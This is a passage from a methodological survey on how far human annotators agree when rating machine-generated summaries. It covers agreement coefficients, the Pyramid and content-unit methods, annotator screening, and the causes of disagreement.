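| 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 1 | 4, 4, **3** |
| 5 | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
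| 7 | 2, 2, 5 | 2, 2, **3** |
| 8 | 5, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 5 |
| 9 | 3, 4, 3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 10 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |

Alpha rises from 0.45 in the first round to 0.84 after the review, although only three of the 30 scores have changed. It rises by the same amount whether the third expert first gave summary 4 a 1 by mistake, or noticed an invented fact that her colleagues missed and gave way because she was outnumbered.

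The 0.41, rather than the 0.71, is therefore the figure to use for how well three new experts would agree, each working alone. Fabbri and colleagues recognised that the procedure could pull scores towards the first-round average, and they encouraged the experts to remain critical. The revised scores may well be more accurate than the originals, since the experts could correct real oversights. The same caution about agreement applies to other studies that settle disputes before using the scores. In *LOOMSUM*, Zhou, You and colleagues (2026) had three annotators check claims in summaries of financial reports, and the annotators discussed any claim that had received both a 1 and a 5 until they agreed on a score.

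Even after the second round, the experts' scores differed most on coherence and relevance. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that these two criteria are more subjective. That is plausible, but they compared the spread of scores on each summary, and most of the systems averaged above 4.7 out of 5 for both consistency and fluency, which left the experts little room to differ on those criteria.

The crowd workers' slightly higher alpha did not reflect how far their scores differed from the experts'. One of the dataset's reference summaries gives the date and place of "the incident", then the American and Russian accounts of where a plane was flying, but never explains what the incident was. The experts gave it 2.0 for coherence and the crowd workers gave it 4.0.

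### Choosing between news summaries in the GPT-3 period

In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared GPT-3 with two other systems by having each summarise 100 recent articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. Three Prolific workers per article picked the best and worst summaries, with ties allowed. The researchers deliberately gave them no definition of quality and asked which summaries they would like to see when browsing the web.

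By majority vote, GPT-3 had the best summary for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC articles, at least 20 percentage points ahead of the runner-up. But the three annotators chose it unanimously for fewer than 30% of the articles, and at least one annotator chose the runner-up for more than 60%.

These results can be compatible. Suppose each of three annotators independently picks GPT-3 55% of the time, regardless of the article. GPT-3 will then get at least two of the three votes on 57% of articles and all three on 17%. A system can therefore win comfortably by majority vote when annotators share a general preference for it but do not agree at all about which articles it handled well.

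Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with professional freelance writers. Six annotators, five of them newly hired on Upwork, each read the same 100 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written which. The researchers kept the average lengths almost equal, at 53 words for the writers and 52 for the model. For each pair, annotators said which summary contained more facts and which they preferred overall, with the option to call the pair equal.

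Alpha was 0.32 for the number of facts and 0.07 for overall preference. The researchers call 0.32 "moderate" and take it as support for their instructions and recruitment, though it is only "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale. It also seems low for a question that sounds like counting, especially since the researchers had already rejected candidates whose answers to trial questions about informativeness differed much from their own.

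The 0.07 means that knowing which summary in a pair one annotator preferred was almost no help in guessing another's choice. As a group, the annotators liked the writers' and the model's summaries equally, but individuals consistently preferred one or the other. One annotator had written some of the summaries for an earlier part of the study, paraphrasing heavily, but still preferred the model's more literal summaries 57% of the time.

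### Agreement near the level of chance

An earlier study, *A Novel ILP Framework for Summarizing Content with High Lexical Variety* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2018), found even less agreement with a cheaper procedure. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers 4 cents to compare two machine summaries with one written by a person. The workers chose one of five answers, from a strong preference for the first summary to a strong preference for the second. Five workers answered each question, and the researchers measured agreement as the share of individual answers that matched the majority. For news, this share was 46.3%.

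That is close to the 45.7% that workers would have scored by clicking at random. When five people each pick one of five answers at random, the most popular answer gets 2.29 votes on average, or 45.7% of the votes. Chance agreement is this high because each worker's own vote counts towards the majority. With only 600 news comparisons, random clicking could easily produce a result half a point higher or lower, so the answers for news were indistinguishable from noise by this measure. Agreement was a little higher for product, film and peer reviews (47.6%) and for students' comments on their lectures (50.3%).

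Some workers probably clicked at random, since 39 of the 160 the researchers checked failed the test. Those who tried may also have struggled, because they never saw the source texts. The result is better evidence of problems with this way of collecting judgements than of how much people agree about news summaries in general.

Length also makes agreement harder. In *SNAC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) asked three experienced Mechanical Turk workers to rate the coherence of 100 machine summaries of whole books on a scale from 1 to 5. Each summary was more than 500 words long. Alpha was 0.19, less than half the figure for the crowd workers in *SummEval*, who rated news summaries of about three sentences.

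The researchers then replaced the single rating with a more detailed task. Annotators read the summary in segments of two to four sentences, marked any words that disrupted the story's coherence, and chose a type of error, such as a character whom the summary had not introduced or a sudden change of scene. Alpha for whether a segment contained any coherence error was 0.69 among crowd workers and 0.90 among three experts, who were the researchers themselves.

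However, the new crowd workers had also passed a paid trial, received individual feedback and studied a full set of expert annotations. This training may have helped as much as the new format. Agreement on exactly which words contained an error also varied by error type. Among crowd workers, alpha was 0.69 for characters the summary had not introduced, but 0.10 for references to events or objects it had not mentioned.

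### Higher agreement in recent studies

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report much higher alphas. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025) evaluated meeting summaries that a language model had written for a particular reader. Annotators received a profile of that reader's role, knowledge and goals, and rated how badly the summary failed the reader on seven criteria. Alpha ranged from 0.68 for fit with the reader's knowledge to 0.84 for factuality.

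The six annotators, students on research contracts, were unusually well prepared. They had a handbook with two examples for every criterion and spent a week practising on ten extra summaries, with individual and group meetings. In the actual evaluation, they took an average of 25 minutes per summary. They could not see each other's ratings, but they met regularly to discuss the definitions, and the researchers returned any work that was incomplete or showed a misunderstanding. The alphas therefore measure agreement among well-trained annotators, and a new group with only the handbook would probably agree less.

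*LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.70 for summaries of product reviews in the first round of annotation and 0.86 in the second. Agreement was highest for faithfulness, which annotators could check against the product's details, and for coverage of the main topics in the reviews. Agreement on relevance improved in the second round, which the researchers credit to guidelines that standardised what counted as important. That explanation is sensible, but testing it would require giving the same guidelines to annotators who had not taken part in the first round.

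Since all these studies used alpha, they can at least be set side by side, although they may not all have measured the distance between scores in the same way. The table also includes the 2026 comparison of human and machine summaries by Liu and colleagues, which the first section described:

| Study | What annotators judged | Annotators | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Better of two news summaries | Screened freelancers | 0.07 |
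| Goyal and colleagues, *SNAC* | Coherence of a book summary | Experienced crowd workers | 0.19 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which of two news summaries has more facts | Screened freelancers | 0.32 |
| Fabbri and colleagues | News summaries, four criteria | Experts working alone | 0.41 |
| Fabbri and colleagues | News summaries, four criteria | Crowd workers | 0.49 |
| Kirstein and colleagues | Meeting summaries for a named reader | Trained students | 0.68 to 0.84 |
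| Goyal and colleagues, *SNAC* | Coherence errors in short segments | Trained crowd workers | 0.69 |
| Liu and colleagues | Summaries from five kinds of source | Crowd workers who matched an expert in a test | 0.70 to 0.84 |
| Fabbri and colleagues | News summaries, four criteria | Experts after seeing each other's scores | 0.71 |

Most of the annotators in the lower half of the table had been trained, tested against an expert or shown their colleagues' scores. Preparation cannot fully explain the differences in agreement, because Zhang and colleagues also screened their annotators. Their study differed from the others in asking annotators to choose between two summaries of nearly equal quality. Annotators agree more easily when the systems differ more.

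Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) provide some support for this in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*. They also asked for overall preferences, and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.558 from pairs of graduate students across five summarisation tasks, including news, dialogue and computer code. But the students compared every system with every other, including older systems that lost consistently to the large language models, so many of the choices must have been easy. Kappa and alpha are not interchangeable, but the difference in formula alone can't explain the gap between 0.56 and 0.07.

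What annotators are asked affects agreement, even when the annotators and the coefficient stay the same. When Chu and colleagues had annotators mark and summarise specific information in reports of medical trials, kappa was at least 0.93 for details that the reports state almost word for word, such as who funded the trial. It was 0.44 for the comparison treatment, which is hard to identify when patients receive several drugs together. Pairs of annotators who both found nothing to mark counted as agreeing perfectly, which may have raised some of these values.

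### Summaries compared with other tasks

A fair test of whether people agree less about summaries than about other generated text needs the same criteria, scale and statistic for every task. Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had two annotators rate each of 8,617 texts from 1 to 5 for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. They measured agreement with r_wg, which compares the variance of the ratings for each text with the variance expected under complete disagreement. A value of 1 means the ratings are identical.

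| Task | Average rating | Agreement (r_wg) |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 4.41 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 4.39 | 0.87 |
| Answers to questions from local users in several languages | 4.45 | 0.86 |
| Answers to Google queries in English | 4.14 | 0.84 |
| News summaries | 4.25 | 0.78 |
| Paraphrases of scientific text | 3.84 | 0.73 |

Agreement was lower for summaries than for translation and question answering, though not the lowest overall. The difference was largest for clarity, where agreement on summaries was 0.68, compared with 0.81 or 0.82 on the other three criteria.

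These values are not corrected for chance, however, and r_wg tends to be high when most ratings are high. The imaginary annotators in the previous section, who give random 4s and 5s without reading, would score above 0.9, higher than any task in the table. Across the six rows, the correlation between average rating and r_wg is 0.87, so part of the gap between tasks may come from how good the texts were. Text quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the summaries had a higher average rating than the answers to Google queries but lower agreement.

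Language could also affect agreement. The translations were from English into Bengali and Hindi, while the summaries were in Arabic, Bengali, English and Hindi, and each language had its own annotators. Headlines, which are very short summaries of articles, had the highest agreement of all. This counts against the idea that summarising news is inherently contentious.

The study is therefore modest evidence that people agree less about news summaries than about translations or answers. It does not show how summaries compare with dialogue, because Alam and colleagues collected no human ratings of chatbot replies. Using a kappa from a separate dialogue study would not solve this, since the choice of criterion alone can change the result as much as it did for Granqvist and colleagues' chemistry experts.

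## Why annotators disagree about summaries, and what reduces it

When agreement is low, researchers often write longer guidelines or look for better annotators, but neither helps much if the researchers have misjudged the cause. Annotators may disagree about which content from the article belongs in the summary, weigh the same faults differently, lose track of a long text or give scores without reading it. Even annotators who share a clear idea of a good summary may disagree when they have to compare several that are almost equally good.

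### Readers who want different content

An article about an earthquake might report the death toll, the epicentre and the progress of the rescue. A short summary has to leave some of this out. If the only instruction is to rate "relevance", an annotator who cares about the rescue will mark down a summary that covers only the death toll and the epicentre, while another finds it complete.

Disagreement about content is easiest to see when annotators pick sentences instead of rating a system's choice. In *Gold Standard Online Debates Summaries and First Experiments Towards Automatic Summarization*, Sanchan, Aker and Bontcheva (2017) asked people to mark the most important fifth of the sentences in online comments about global warming. Five people marked each comment, and Cohen's kappa averaged 0.28. The researchers cite kappas of 0.20 to 0.50 from earlier work on news summaries, so disagreement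 is not limited to debates.

Sanchan and colleagues attribute the low agreement to repetition. Debaters make the same point in different words, such as "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is an undisputed scientific fact", and annotators with room for only one sentence pick different versions. To test this, the researchers counted two sentences as the same choice if a program scored them as similar. Kappa rose to 0.36 according to their text and 0.38 according to their table. But the table also gives 0.38 for the strictest setting, which counts sentences as the same only if they have a perfect similarity score. Paraphrases therefore can't explain the rise, and disagreement about what was important remains the likelier cause of the low agreement.

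Telling annotators what the reader wants should reduce disagreement. In *ASPECTNEWS*, Ahuja, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave Mechanical Turk workers the first ten sentences of CNN/DailyMail articles about earthquakes or fraud. The instructions named one topic of interest, such as where the earthquake happened or how the recovery was going. The three sentences workers chose most often for each topic were identical to the sentences that best matched the article's published highlights in only one or two articles in a hundred, so a reader's purpose changes which sentences belong in the summary.

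Five workers read each article. Of the sentences chosen by at least one worker, 7% were chosen by all five and 20% by only one. Random selection at the same rate would have given about 0.2% and 47%. The workers clearly agreed more than chance would predict, although a shared habit of picking opening sentences may explain part of this. In pilot studies, annotators given a stated purpose knew the topic but were often unsure how notable a fact had to be to belong in the summary.

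In their study of medical trial reports, Chu and colleagues set a cut-off by listing, for each of 16 topics, the facts that a summary had to contain, such as the number of patients and their disease. Two annotators then independently chose the relevant sentences, with an average kappa of 0.80. Abstracts of medical trials are short and follow a standard pattern, so the task was easier than choosing sentences from news. A news study could still use this method by telling annotators that the reader lives abroad and wants to know how many people died, where, and what aid the survivors need.

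However, the result then applies only to that reader. The best system for people interested in aid may not be the best for people interested in geology, so each purpose needs its own set of ratings. Researchers who want to claim that a system is better for readers in general would have to pay for several sets.

### One score for several qualities

Annotators can agree on the strengths of two summaries and still prefer different ones. Suppose both give summary A a 5 for brevity and a 3 for detail, and give summary B the reverse. If one annotator weights brevity at 70% and detail at 30%, her overall scores are 4.4 for A and 3.6 for B. If the other reverses those weights, his are 3.6 for A and 4.4 for B. This may be why Zhang and colleagues' annotators agreed so much less on which of two news summaries they preferred than on which had more facts.

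The halo effect can undermine the obvious remedy of asking about one quality at a time. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers rated summaries from 12 systems on a scale of 1 to 5. In one task, they rated how much they liked each summary without seeing the article. In another, they read the article and rated how well the summary covered its important information. Alpha was 0.35 in the first task and 0.22 in the second, even though the second question was more precise.

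The researchers then examined four annotators who had each scored about 20 examples. An annotator's coverage scores correlated at 0.40 with how much the same person had liked the summaries when reading them without the article, but only at 0.19 with other people's coverage scores. The sample is small, and the average of a few other annotators' scores is noisy and so hard to predict. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that annotators based their coverage scores partly on which summary they liked.

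Length may have influenced both answers. Across the 12 systems, average summary length correlated at 0.83 with liking and 0.88 with rated coverage. Longer summaries can contain more of the important information, so the correlation with coverage isn't necessarily a bias. The correlation with liking is harder to justify this way, because the workers had no article to check the information against.

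Narrow questions also miss problems that researchers forget to ask about. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) notes that human studies of the time sometimes asked about relevance and fluency but did not explicitly check whether the summaries were true to the article. Its authors checked 200 machine-written summaries and found factual problems in 60. Even perfect agreement among annotators about fluency would not have revealed these problems.

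### Scoring one fact at a time

The narrowest useful question is whether a summary contains a particular fact. Researchers have used it to measure content since the early 2000s. *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries* (Passonneau and Nenkova, 2003) proposed scoring summaries against a weighted list of facts, called a pyramid. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) developed the method from the premise that no single best summary exists.

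The Pyramid method starts with several human-written summaries of the same source. Annotators identify the separate pieces of information in them, known as *content units*, and match those that express the same fact in different words. The weight of each unit is the number of human summaries that contain it. Here is an invented example in which four editors have summarised an article about a town council:

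| Content unit | Weight |
|---|---|
| The council approved the budget | 4 |
| Property tax will rise by 3% | 3 |
| The main library will close | 2 |
| The debate lasted six hours | 1 |

To score a new summary, annotators find the units it contains, add up their weights and divide by the highest total possible with that number of units. A summary that mentions the approval and the library gets 4 + 2 = 6 out of a possible 4 + 3 = 7, or 0.86. A summary that mentions the tax and the library gets 5/7, or 0.71, as does one that mentions the approval and the length of the debate. In *The Pyramid Method*, Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown wanted an evaluation that allows for equally good summaries with different content.

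The method uses the editors' disagreement as data. Two of the four editors included the library closure, so it is weighted by that count, and nobody has to decide whether it is important. However, someone must write several summaries of every article and then find and match the units in them.

Liu and colleagues reduced this work by using one reference summary per article and giving every fact the same weight. Their method has three steps:

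1. The researchers split the reference summary into *atomic content units*, each with one fact and the few words needed to understand it. "A storm closed two schools in Leeds" might become "A storm closed schools", "The storm closed two schools" and "The schools were in Leeds".
2. Crowd workers who have passed a test read a system's summary and say whether it contains each unit.
3. The summary's score is the share of units it contains. "A storm shut schools in Leeds" contains two of the three, so it scores 0.67.

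Alpha for these scores was 0.76, compared with 0.66 for an earlier collection that used similar units and 0.22 to 0.35 when workers from the same pool rated summaries from 1 to 5. The last comparison is good evidence that the question can affect agreement more than the people answering it, though the two sets of scores cover partly different articles.

Longer summaries have an advantage under this method. GSum's summaries averaged 78 words and contained 44.5% of the units, while GLOBAL's averaged 56 words and contained 36.4%. The researchers therefore also calculated a version of the score that penalises summaries longer than the reference, which reduced the gap between the two systems from 8.1 points to 0.8.

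A more serious limitation is that the reference writer has already decided which facts matter. The crowd workers agreed so well partly because they no longer had to make that decision. The published highlights in CNN/DailyMail are also far from ideal references. Liu and colleagues found that their length-adjusted score barely correlated with rated coverage across the 12 systems (−0.09). In a separate comparison of four systems, GPT-3's summaries had the highest coverage rating, 3.76, but contained the smallest share of the units, 27%. Those from BRIO, a smaller system trained on news summaries, were rated 3.49 and contained 43%. Switching methods to get a higher alpha could therefore change which system ranks first.

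The CNN/DailyMail references contained about 11 units each, so using units in the typical study of 100 articles, four systems and three annotators would require roughly 13,000 yes-or-no answers instead of 1,200 relevance ratings. The researchers would first have to write about 1,100 units.

### Checking long summaries clause by clause

Small units also help annotators judge faithfulness, especially in long summaries, where they have to remember many claims and check them against thousands of words. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed research on summaries of at least 150 words and found 44 papers with human evaluations. In 37 of these, annotators judged the whole summary at once.

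Krishna and colleagues instead split each summary at conjunctions and punctuation into short clauses. Three freelancers marked every clause as supported by the source or not, and the share of supported clauses became the faithfulness score. If an annotator marks 17 of 20 clauses as supported, the summary gets 85 out of 100. The researchers compared this with scores for whole summaries, using 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. They measured how much the annotators' scores for the same summary varied, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale:

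| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

These figures make the evidence for the improvement look stronger than it is, because averaging many answers reduces variation even if the answers are worthless. If annotators ignored the text and marked each of 20 clauses as supported with a probability of 85%, their scores would have a standard deviation of only about 8 points. Different people also did the two tasks, which may have affected the comparison.

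Fleiss kappa for the individual clauses is better evidence, since it would be near zero for random marking. It was 0.74 for the stories and 0.53 for the biomedical articles. The whole-summary scores have no matching kappa, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The clause scores increased precision but did not change the ranking of the systems.

Annotators needed a median of 41 seconds per clause in a related test, or about 14 minutes for a summary with 20 clauses. Krishna and colleagues tested two ways to save time. Giving each annotator a different random half of the clauses kept the ranking of summaries close to the ranking from all the clauses, with a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, but raised the standard deviation by 30% to 40%. Highlighting source passages that seemed relevant made annotators neither faster overall nor more accurate, and most said they had to read the whole document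 anyway.

Judging clauses separately helps less with news, because an XSum summary has only two or three clauses and judging each one is hardly different from judging the whole. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) studied the answer format instead. They had crowd workers judge news summaries on a Likert scale and by best-worst scaling, and tried to make the answers more reliable with a longer rating scale and a new way of calculating best-worst scores. Such changes can help annotators express what they have noticed, but an annotator who misses a false date will give the wrong answer in any format.

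Counting clauses or content units also leaves out part of what readers value. Unless researchers add weights, getting the name of someone who died wrong counts the same as a wrong adjective. A summary can also get full marks for its facts while presenting them in a confusing order. Krishna and colleagues tested only faithfulness and warn that their findings may not apply to coherence or to the choice of important content. Researchers who want to know which summary people would rather read still need to ask readers directly.

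### Careless or unqualified annotators

Annotators who don't read the texts lower agreement whatever the question is. *A Needle in a Haystack* describes an attempt to remove them before the main work began. The initial pool was 200 experienced Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with approval rates of at least 99%. They received training, answered yes-or-no questions about three summaries and took an attention check, which 62 failed. Excluding those 62 raised alpha from an average of 0.25 to 0.41, which gives some idea of how much disagreement came from people who weren't trying.

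Only 26 workers matched the researchers' own answers closely enough to continue. They were given ten more tasks, each with four summaries to score for important content, and 12 workers finished them. In a final test, eight of the 12 rated how much information each summary shared with a reference. Their alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.08 among 276 unselected workers. Practice may explain part of the difference, since the unselected workers completed about two tasks each and the selected ones completed 30.

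The researchers also tried filtering the unselected workers' ratings afterwards. Removing people who had worked too fast or done fewer than three tasks barely changed alpha. Alpha rose more when they used a statistical model that estimates each worker's competence from how well their answers fit with everyone else's. At the model's strictest setting, alpha reached 0.75, but only 18 of the 30 tasks still had ratings, from an average of 1.2 workers each. Screening people first avoids paying for so many unusable ratings.

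High agreement did not show that the selected workers were right. On 50 questions from the final test, their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with those of experts. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, so the workers' scores might have matched the experts' fairly well or run opposite to them. Scores from GPT-4, then a new model, had a correlation of 0.83 with the expert scores, so the expert scores were not just noise. The selected workers may have agreed with each other because they shared a misunderstanding.

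Screening annotators with planted errors directly tests whether their judgements are correct. Krishna and colleagues altered half of the clauses in a set of summaries, for example by swapping names or adding a "not", and asked candidates which clauses the source supported. Crowd workers were right 62% of the time, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

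Agreement and accuracy should rise together on a task like this. If half the clauses are false and annotators make mistakes independently and equally often on true and false clauses, kappa is (2a − 1)², where a is accuracy. That gives a kappa of 0.06 at 62% accuracy and 0.64 at 90%. The observed kappas were slightly higher, perhaps because some clauses misled several annotators. No such formula exists for coherence, because researchers can't say in advance which score is correct.

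Selecting annotators costs money before the study produces any results. Finding the 12 workers in *A Needle in a Haystack* cost $514, or about $43 each, even though the first test paid the equivalent of only $2 an hour. At fair pay, the search would cost several times as much, which makes hiring a few freelancers with known qualifications look less expensive by comparison.

### Summaries that are too alike

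Careful annotators with a precise question can still have low agreement if the summaries hardly differ. Suppose annotators' disagreements have a variance of 0.5. If the summaries range from terrible to excellent and the variance between them is 1.5, the intraclass correlation is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. If all the systems are good and the variance between summaries is only 0.1, the same annotators' correlation drops to 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.17.

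Better guidelines can't create differences between summaries that are equally good. Researchers can instead use a harder test, such as longer articles or questions about details that current systems often get wrong. They can also have annotators compare summaries directly, which may bring out small differences. But the harder articles may be unlike those readers usually want summarised, so a difference found there may not matter much in practice.

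Planted errors are useful here too. If annotators reliably mark down a summary with a changed date but give all the unaltered summaries similar scores, the systems are probably close in quality, and a tie is a good result.

### Finding the cause in the ratings

A single agreement figure doesn't show which of these causes led annotators to disagree. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes how measuring agreement has become more complicated as annotation has expanded from sorting texts into categories to rating them and making subjective judgements. Even a well-chosen coefficient reduces all the ratings to one number, so researchers can learn more by repeating some items, looking at each annotator separately and dividing the variance among its sources.

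Repeated items measure how consistent annotators are with themselves. Granqvist and colleagues had each of five experts score five of their 30 chemistry answers twice. The experts gave the same score both times in 82% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.69, compared with an average of 0.59 between different experts. The small gap suggests that much of the disagreement between experts came from inconsistency in each expert's own scoring. Five repeated answers are too few to be sure, and experts who remembered their first score would seem more consistent than they were. A larger study should repeat perhaps a tenth of its items and leave several days between the two readings.

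Checking each annotator's scores separately can reveal problems that an average hides. Granqvist and colleagues found that, on one of the four criteria, one expert marked 1 of the 30 answers as below target and another marked 13. The experts had evidently interpreted the rubric differently, so a clearer definition would be the first thing to try. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, one worker who had passed the entrance test disagreed with almost everyone in the next stage. Timing data showed that this worker usually submitted scores before a normal reader could have finished the article. Excluding this worker raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.45.

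*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Amidei, 2021) recommends item response theory, a method from educational testing that resembles the threshold model for Likert scales. Fitted to each annotator separately, it estimates how good a text has to be before that person gives it a 3, a 4 or a 5. An annotator whose thresholds are far from the others' may be unusually strict or may have misunderstood the criterion.

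A standard analysis of variance shows how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. The coherence study from the first section, with three annotators and eight summaries, is small enough to check by hand. The annotators' average scores were 1.88, 3.13 and 4.38, while the summaries' averages ranged from 2.00 to 4.00. Differences in annotators' strictness account for 70% of the variation, differences between summaries for 20%, and everything else for 10%. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from strictness, and there is no sign of careless reading.

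This calculation works only if annotators score the same summaries. Even then, the leftover 10% includes both lasting differences of opinion about particular summaries and inconsistent scoring. Separating the two requires each annotator to score some summaries more than once.

The next table shows three invented studies in which annotators agree equally badly for different reasons. The upper rows give the variance from each source, and the last two rows are intraclass correlations:

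| | Different opinions | Careless scoring | Similar summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between summaries | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Annotators' strictness | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Lasting differences of opinion | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Inconsistency between readings | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Total variance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Agreement between two annotators | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Agreement with one's own earlier scores | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

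In the first study, each annotator scores consistently but disagrees with the others, so the researchers should specify the intended reader or ask narrower questions. In the second, annotators can't reproduce their own scores, so the researchers need better screening, an easier task or more ratings per summary. In the third, agreement is low only because the summaries differ from one another even less than the annotators' scores do. Two annotators there typically differ by about half a point, compared with 1.2 points in the first study.

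### Disagreement worth keeping

Some disagreement remains after repeated attempts to improve the guidelines. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, studied this with short questions about Wikipedia passages, like those a question-writing system might produce. Annotators judged the language of each question and whether the passage answered it. After each of the first three rounds, they discussed their differences and the researchers revised the guidelines, as Amidei describes in his thesis.

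In the first round, annotators rated grammar and fluency as a single criterion and disagreed on 46% of the questions. In the second round, which used new questions and a shorter scale, they disagreed on 40%. The researchers then split the criterion into three yes-or-no judgements. Disagreement was 16% for grammar and 20% for whether the question was understandable, but 43% for fluency. The researchers could now see where annotators disagreed, but the narrower judgements had not removed the disagreement. Over the study, kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.64 across the criteria.

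The discussions revealed several reasons for disagreement. Some annotators preferred "which city" to "what city". Only annotators who knew the television series *Doctor Who* could understand the scrambled question "How many Time incarnations can a Lord have?" Annotators also disagreed about whether a passage saying that a Bible had been printed in Paris answered a question about where it was first published. Some did not notice that a question had "Palace of Four Windows" where the passage had "Four Winds".

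Amidei and colleagues call the causes "ineliminable", but some of them seem removable. An annotator who misses the word "Windows" has made a mistake, and a rule about permitted inferences would settle the printed Bible case. The study was also small, with 100 questions and four annotators in most rounds. *RankME* (2018), the paper on magnitude estimation, points out that researchers tend to blame inconsistent ratings on personal preferences when a better experimental design could reduce the inconsistency. But differences in knowledge and taste are harder to remove, and they affect summaries too. A news summary that mentions "quantitative easing" without explaining it is clear to an economist and obscure to many other readers.

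Forcing agreement in such a case can hide a weakness. Suppose five economists give that summary a 5 for clarity and five other readers give it a 2, while all ten give a rival summary a 4. The first summary averages 3.5 and loses. If the researchers tell annotators to assume that readers know the technical terms, everyone may give the first summary a 5, and it wins with perfect agreement. That instruction makes sense for a service used by banks, but on a general news site it would reward summaries that half the audience can't follow. Amidei and colleagues similarly warn that pursuing agreement for its own sake could reward text that is less like natural human language.

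A disagreement is therefore worth settling when the question has the same answer for every reader. If two annotators disagree about whether the article gives a certain date, they should look again, because one of them is wrong. If they disagree about which details were interesting, a discussion may only show who is more persuasive. For this reason, Ahuja and colleagues chose not to create a consensus summary and instead used the share of annotators who had picked each sentence.

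Majority votes also hide such differences. Granqvist and colleagues report that the more permissive experts dominated the majority vote on the criterion that the experts had interpreted so differently, and they treat that criterion as the least reliable of the four.

Annotators can also flag texts that have more than one reasonable reading. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students classified sentences from TED talks by the kind of opinion expressed. They could also choose "Ambiguous" or "Uncertain", and the researchers hoped these options would show which categories were hard to tell apart. The students did not reach high agreement, but most were not native English speakers and they had no time to discuss their differences in pairs. A summarisation study could offer similar options, such as "depends on the reader"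 and "I could not tell", to separate differences of taste from difficulty understanding the text.

Preserving real differences between readers requires more annotators. If two out of three people give a summary a 5 and the third gives it a 2, the third may be a different kind of reader or may have skipped a paragraph. With ten economists and ten other readers, researchers can compare the two groups' averages and report both, though this takes nearly seven times as many ratings as using three annotators.

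## Whether average scores hold up when individual ratings disagree

Most studies have far fewer than twenty annotators per summary, and researchers average the scores even when the annotators disagree. Krippendorff thought that researchers should not rely on data whose agreement falls below his cut-off, which most published evaluations of generated text would fail to meet. Amidei quotes his warning that, without convincing evidence of reliability, "doubts as to what these data mean prevail".

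In *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei and colleagues reply that the rule suits tasks with a correct answer but not judgements of fluency or usefulness, where two people can hold different but equally valid opinions. In his thesis, Amidei imagines two annotators deciding whether a short biography clearly answers whether Frank Zappa died at 53. The biography gives only his dates of birth and death. One annotator says yes, and the other says no because readers have to subtract to work out his age. Amidei and colleagues want researchers to report a correlation alongside the agreement coefficient, to show whether annotators' scores rise and fall together even when they differ.

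### Scores that differ but move together

If annotator B always gives one point less than annotator A, they never agree, but their scores have a correlation of 1. Krippendorff considered this a reason not to use correlation as a measure of reliability. Correlation measures how closely B's scores Y follow a line Y = a + bX, where X is A's score and a and b can take any value, whereas agreement requires Y = X.

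Whether annotators' scores need to match or only correlate depends on what the researchers want to claim. If they say that a system writes good summaries because it averages 4.2, a stricter group of annotators might have given it 3.2, and a high correlation would not have revealed that difference. If they say only that one system is better than another, and every annotator scored both, constant differences in strictness cancel out. This applies to the coherence study from the first section, where pairs of annotators had an average correlation of 0.67 although their scores never matched.

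Amidei and colleagues tested their argument on three datasets, using a rank correlation called *gamma*. To calculate it, researchers count the pairs of items that two annotators put in the same order (C) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (D), leaving out any pair to which either annotator gave equal scores. Gamma is (C − D) / (C + D).

In the largest dataset, Flickr-8k, three experts rated 5,822 image descriptions for correctness on a scale from 1 to 4. Fleiss kappa was 0.52, below Krippendorff's cut-off, but gamma was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second consistently gave higher scores than the first, and the third gave higher scores than the second. This is good evidence that they differed mainly in strictness.

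The pilot study is weaker evidence. Seven annotators judged ten questions about short texts, and the three native English speakers had a gamma of 1 for fluency, although their kappa was below 0.4. Gamma can easily be 1 for yes-or-no answers like theirs because it leaves out ties. Suppose one annotator calls a single question fluent, and another calls six fluent, including that one. They disagree on five of the ten questions, their kappa is −0.10 and their ordinary correlation is 0.27, but their gamma is 1. Amidei and colleagues acknowledge that gamma tends to be higher than other correlation coefficients.

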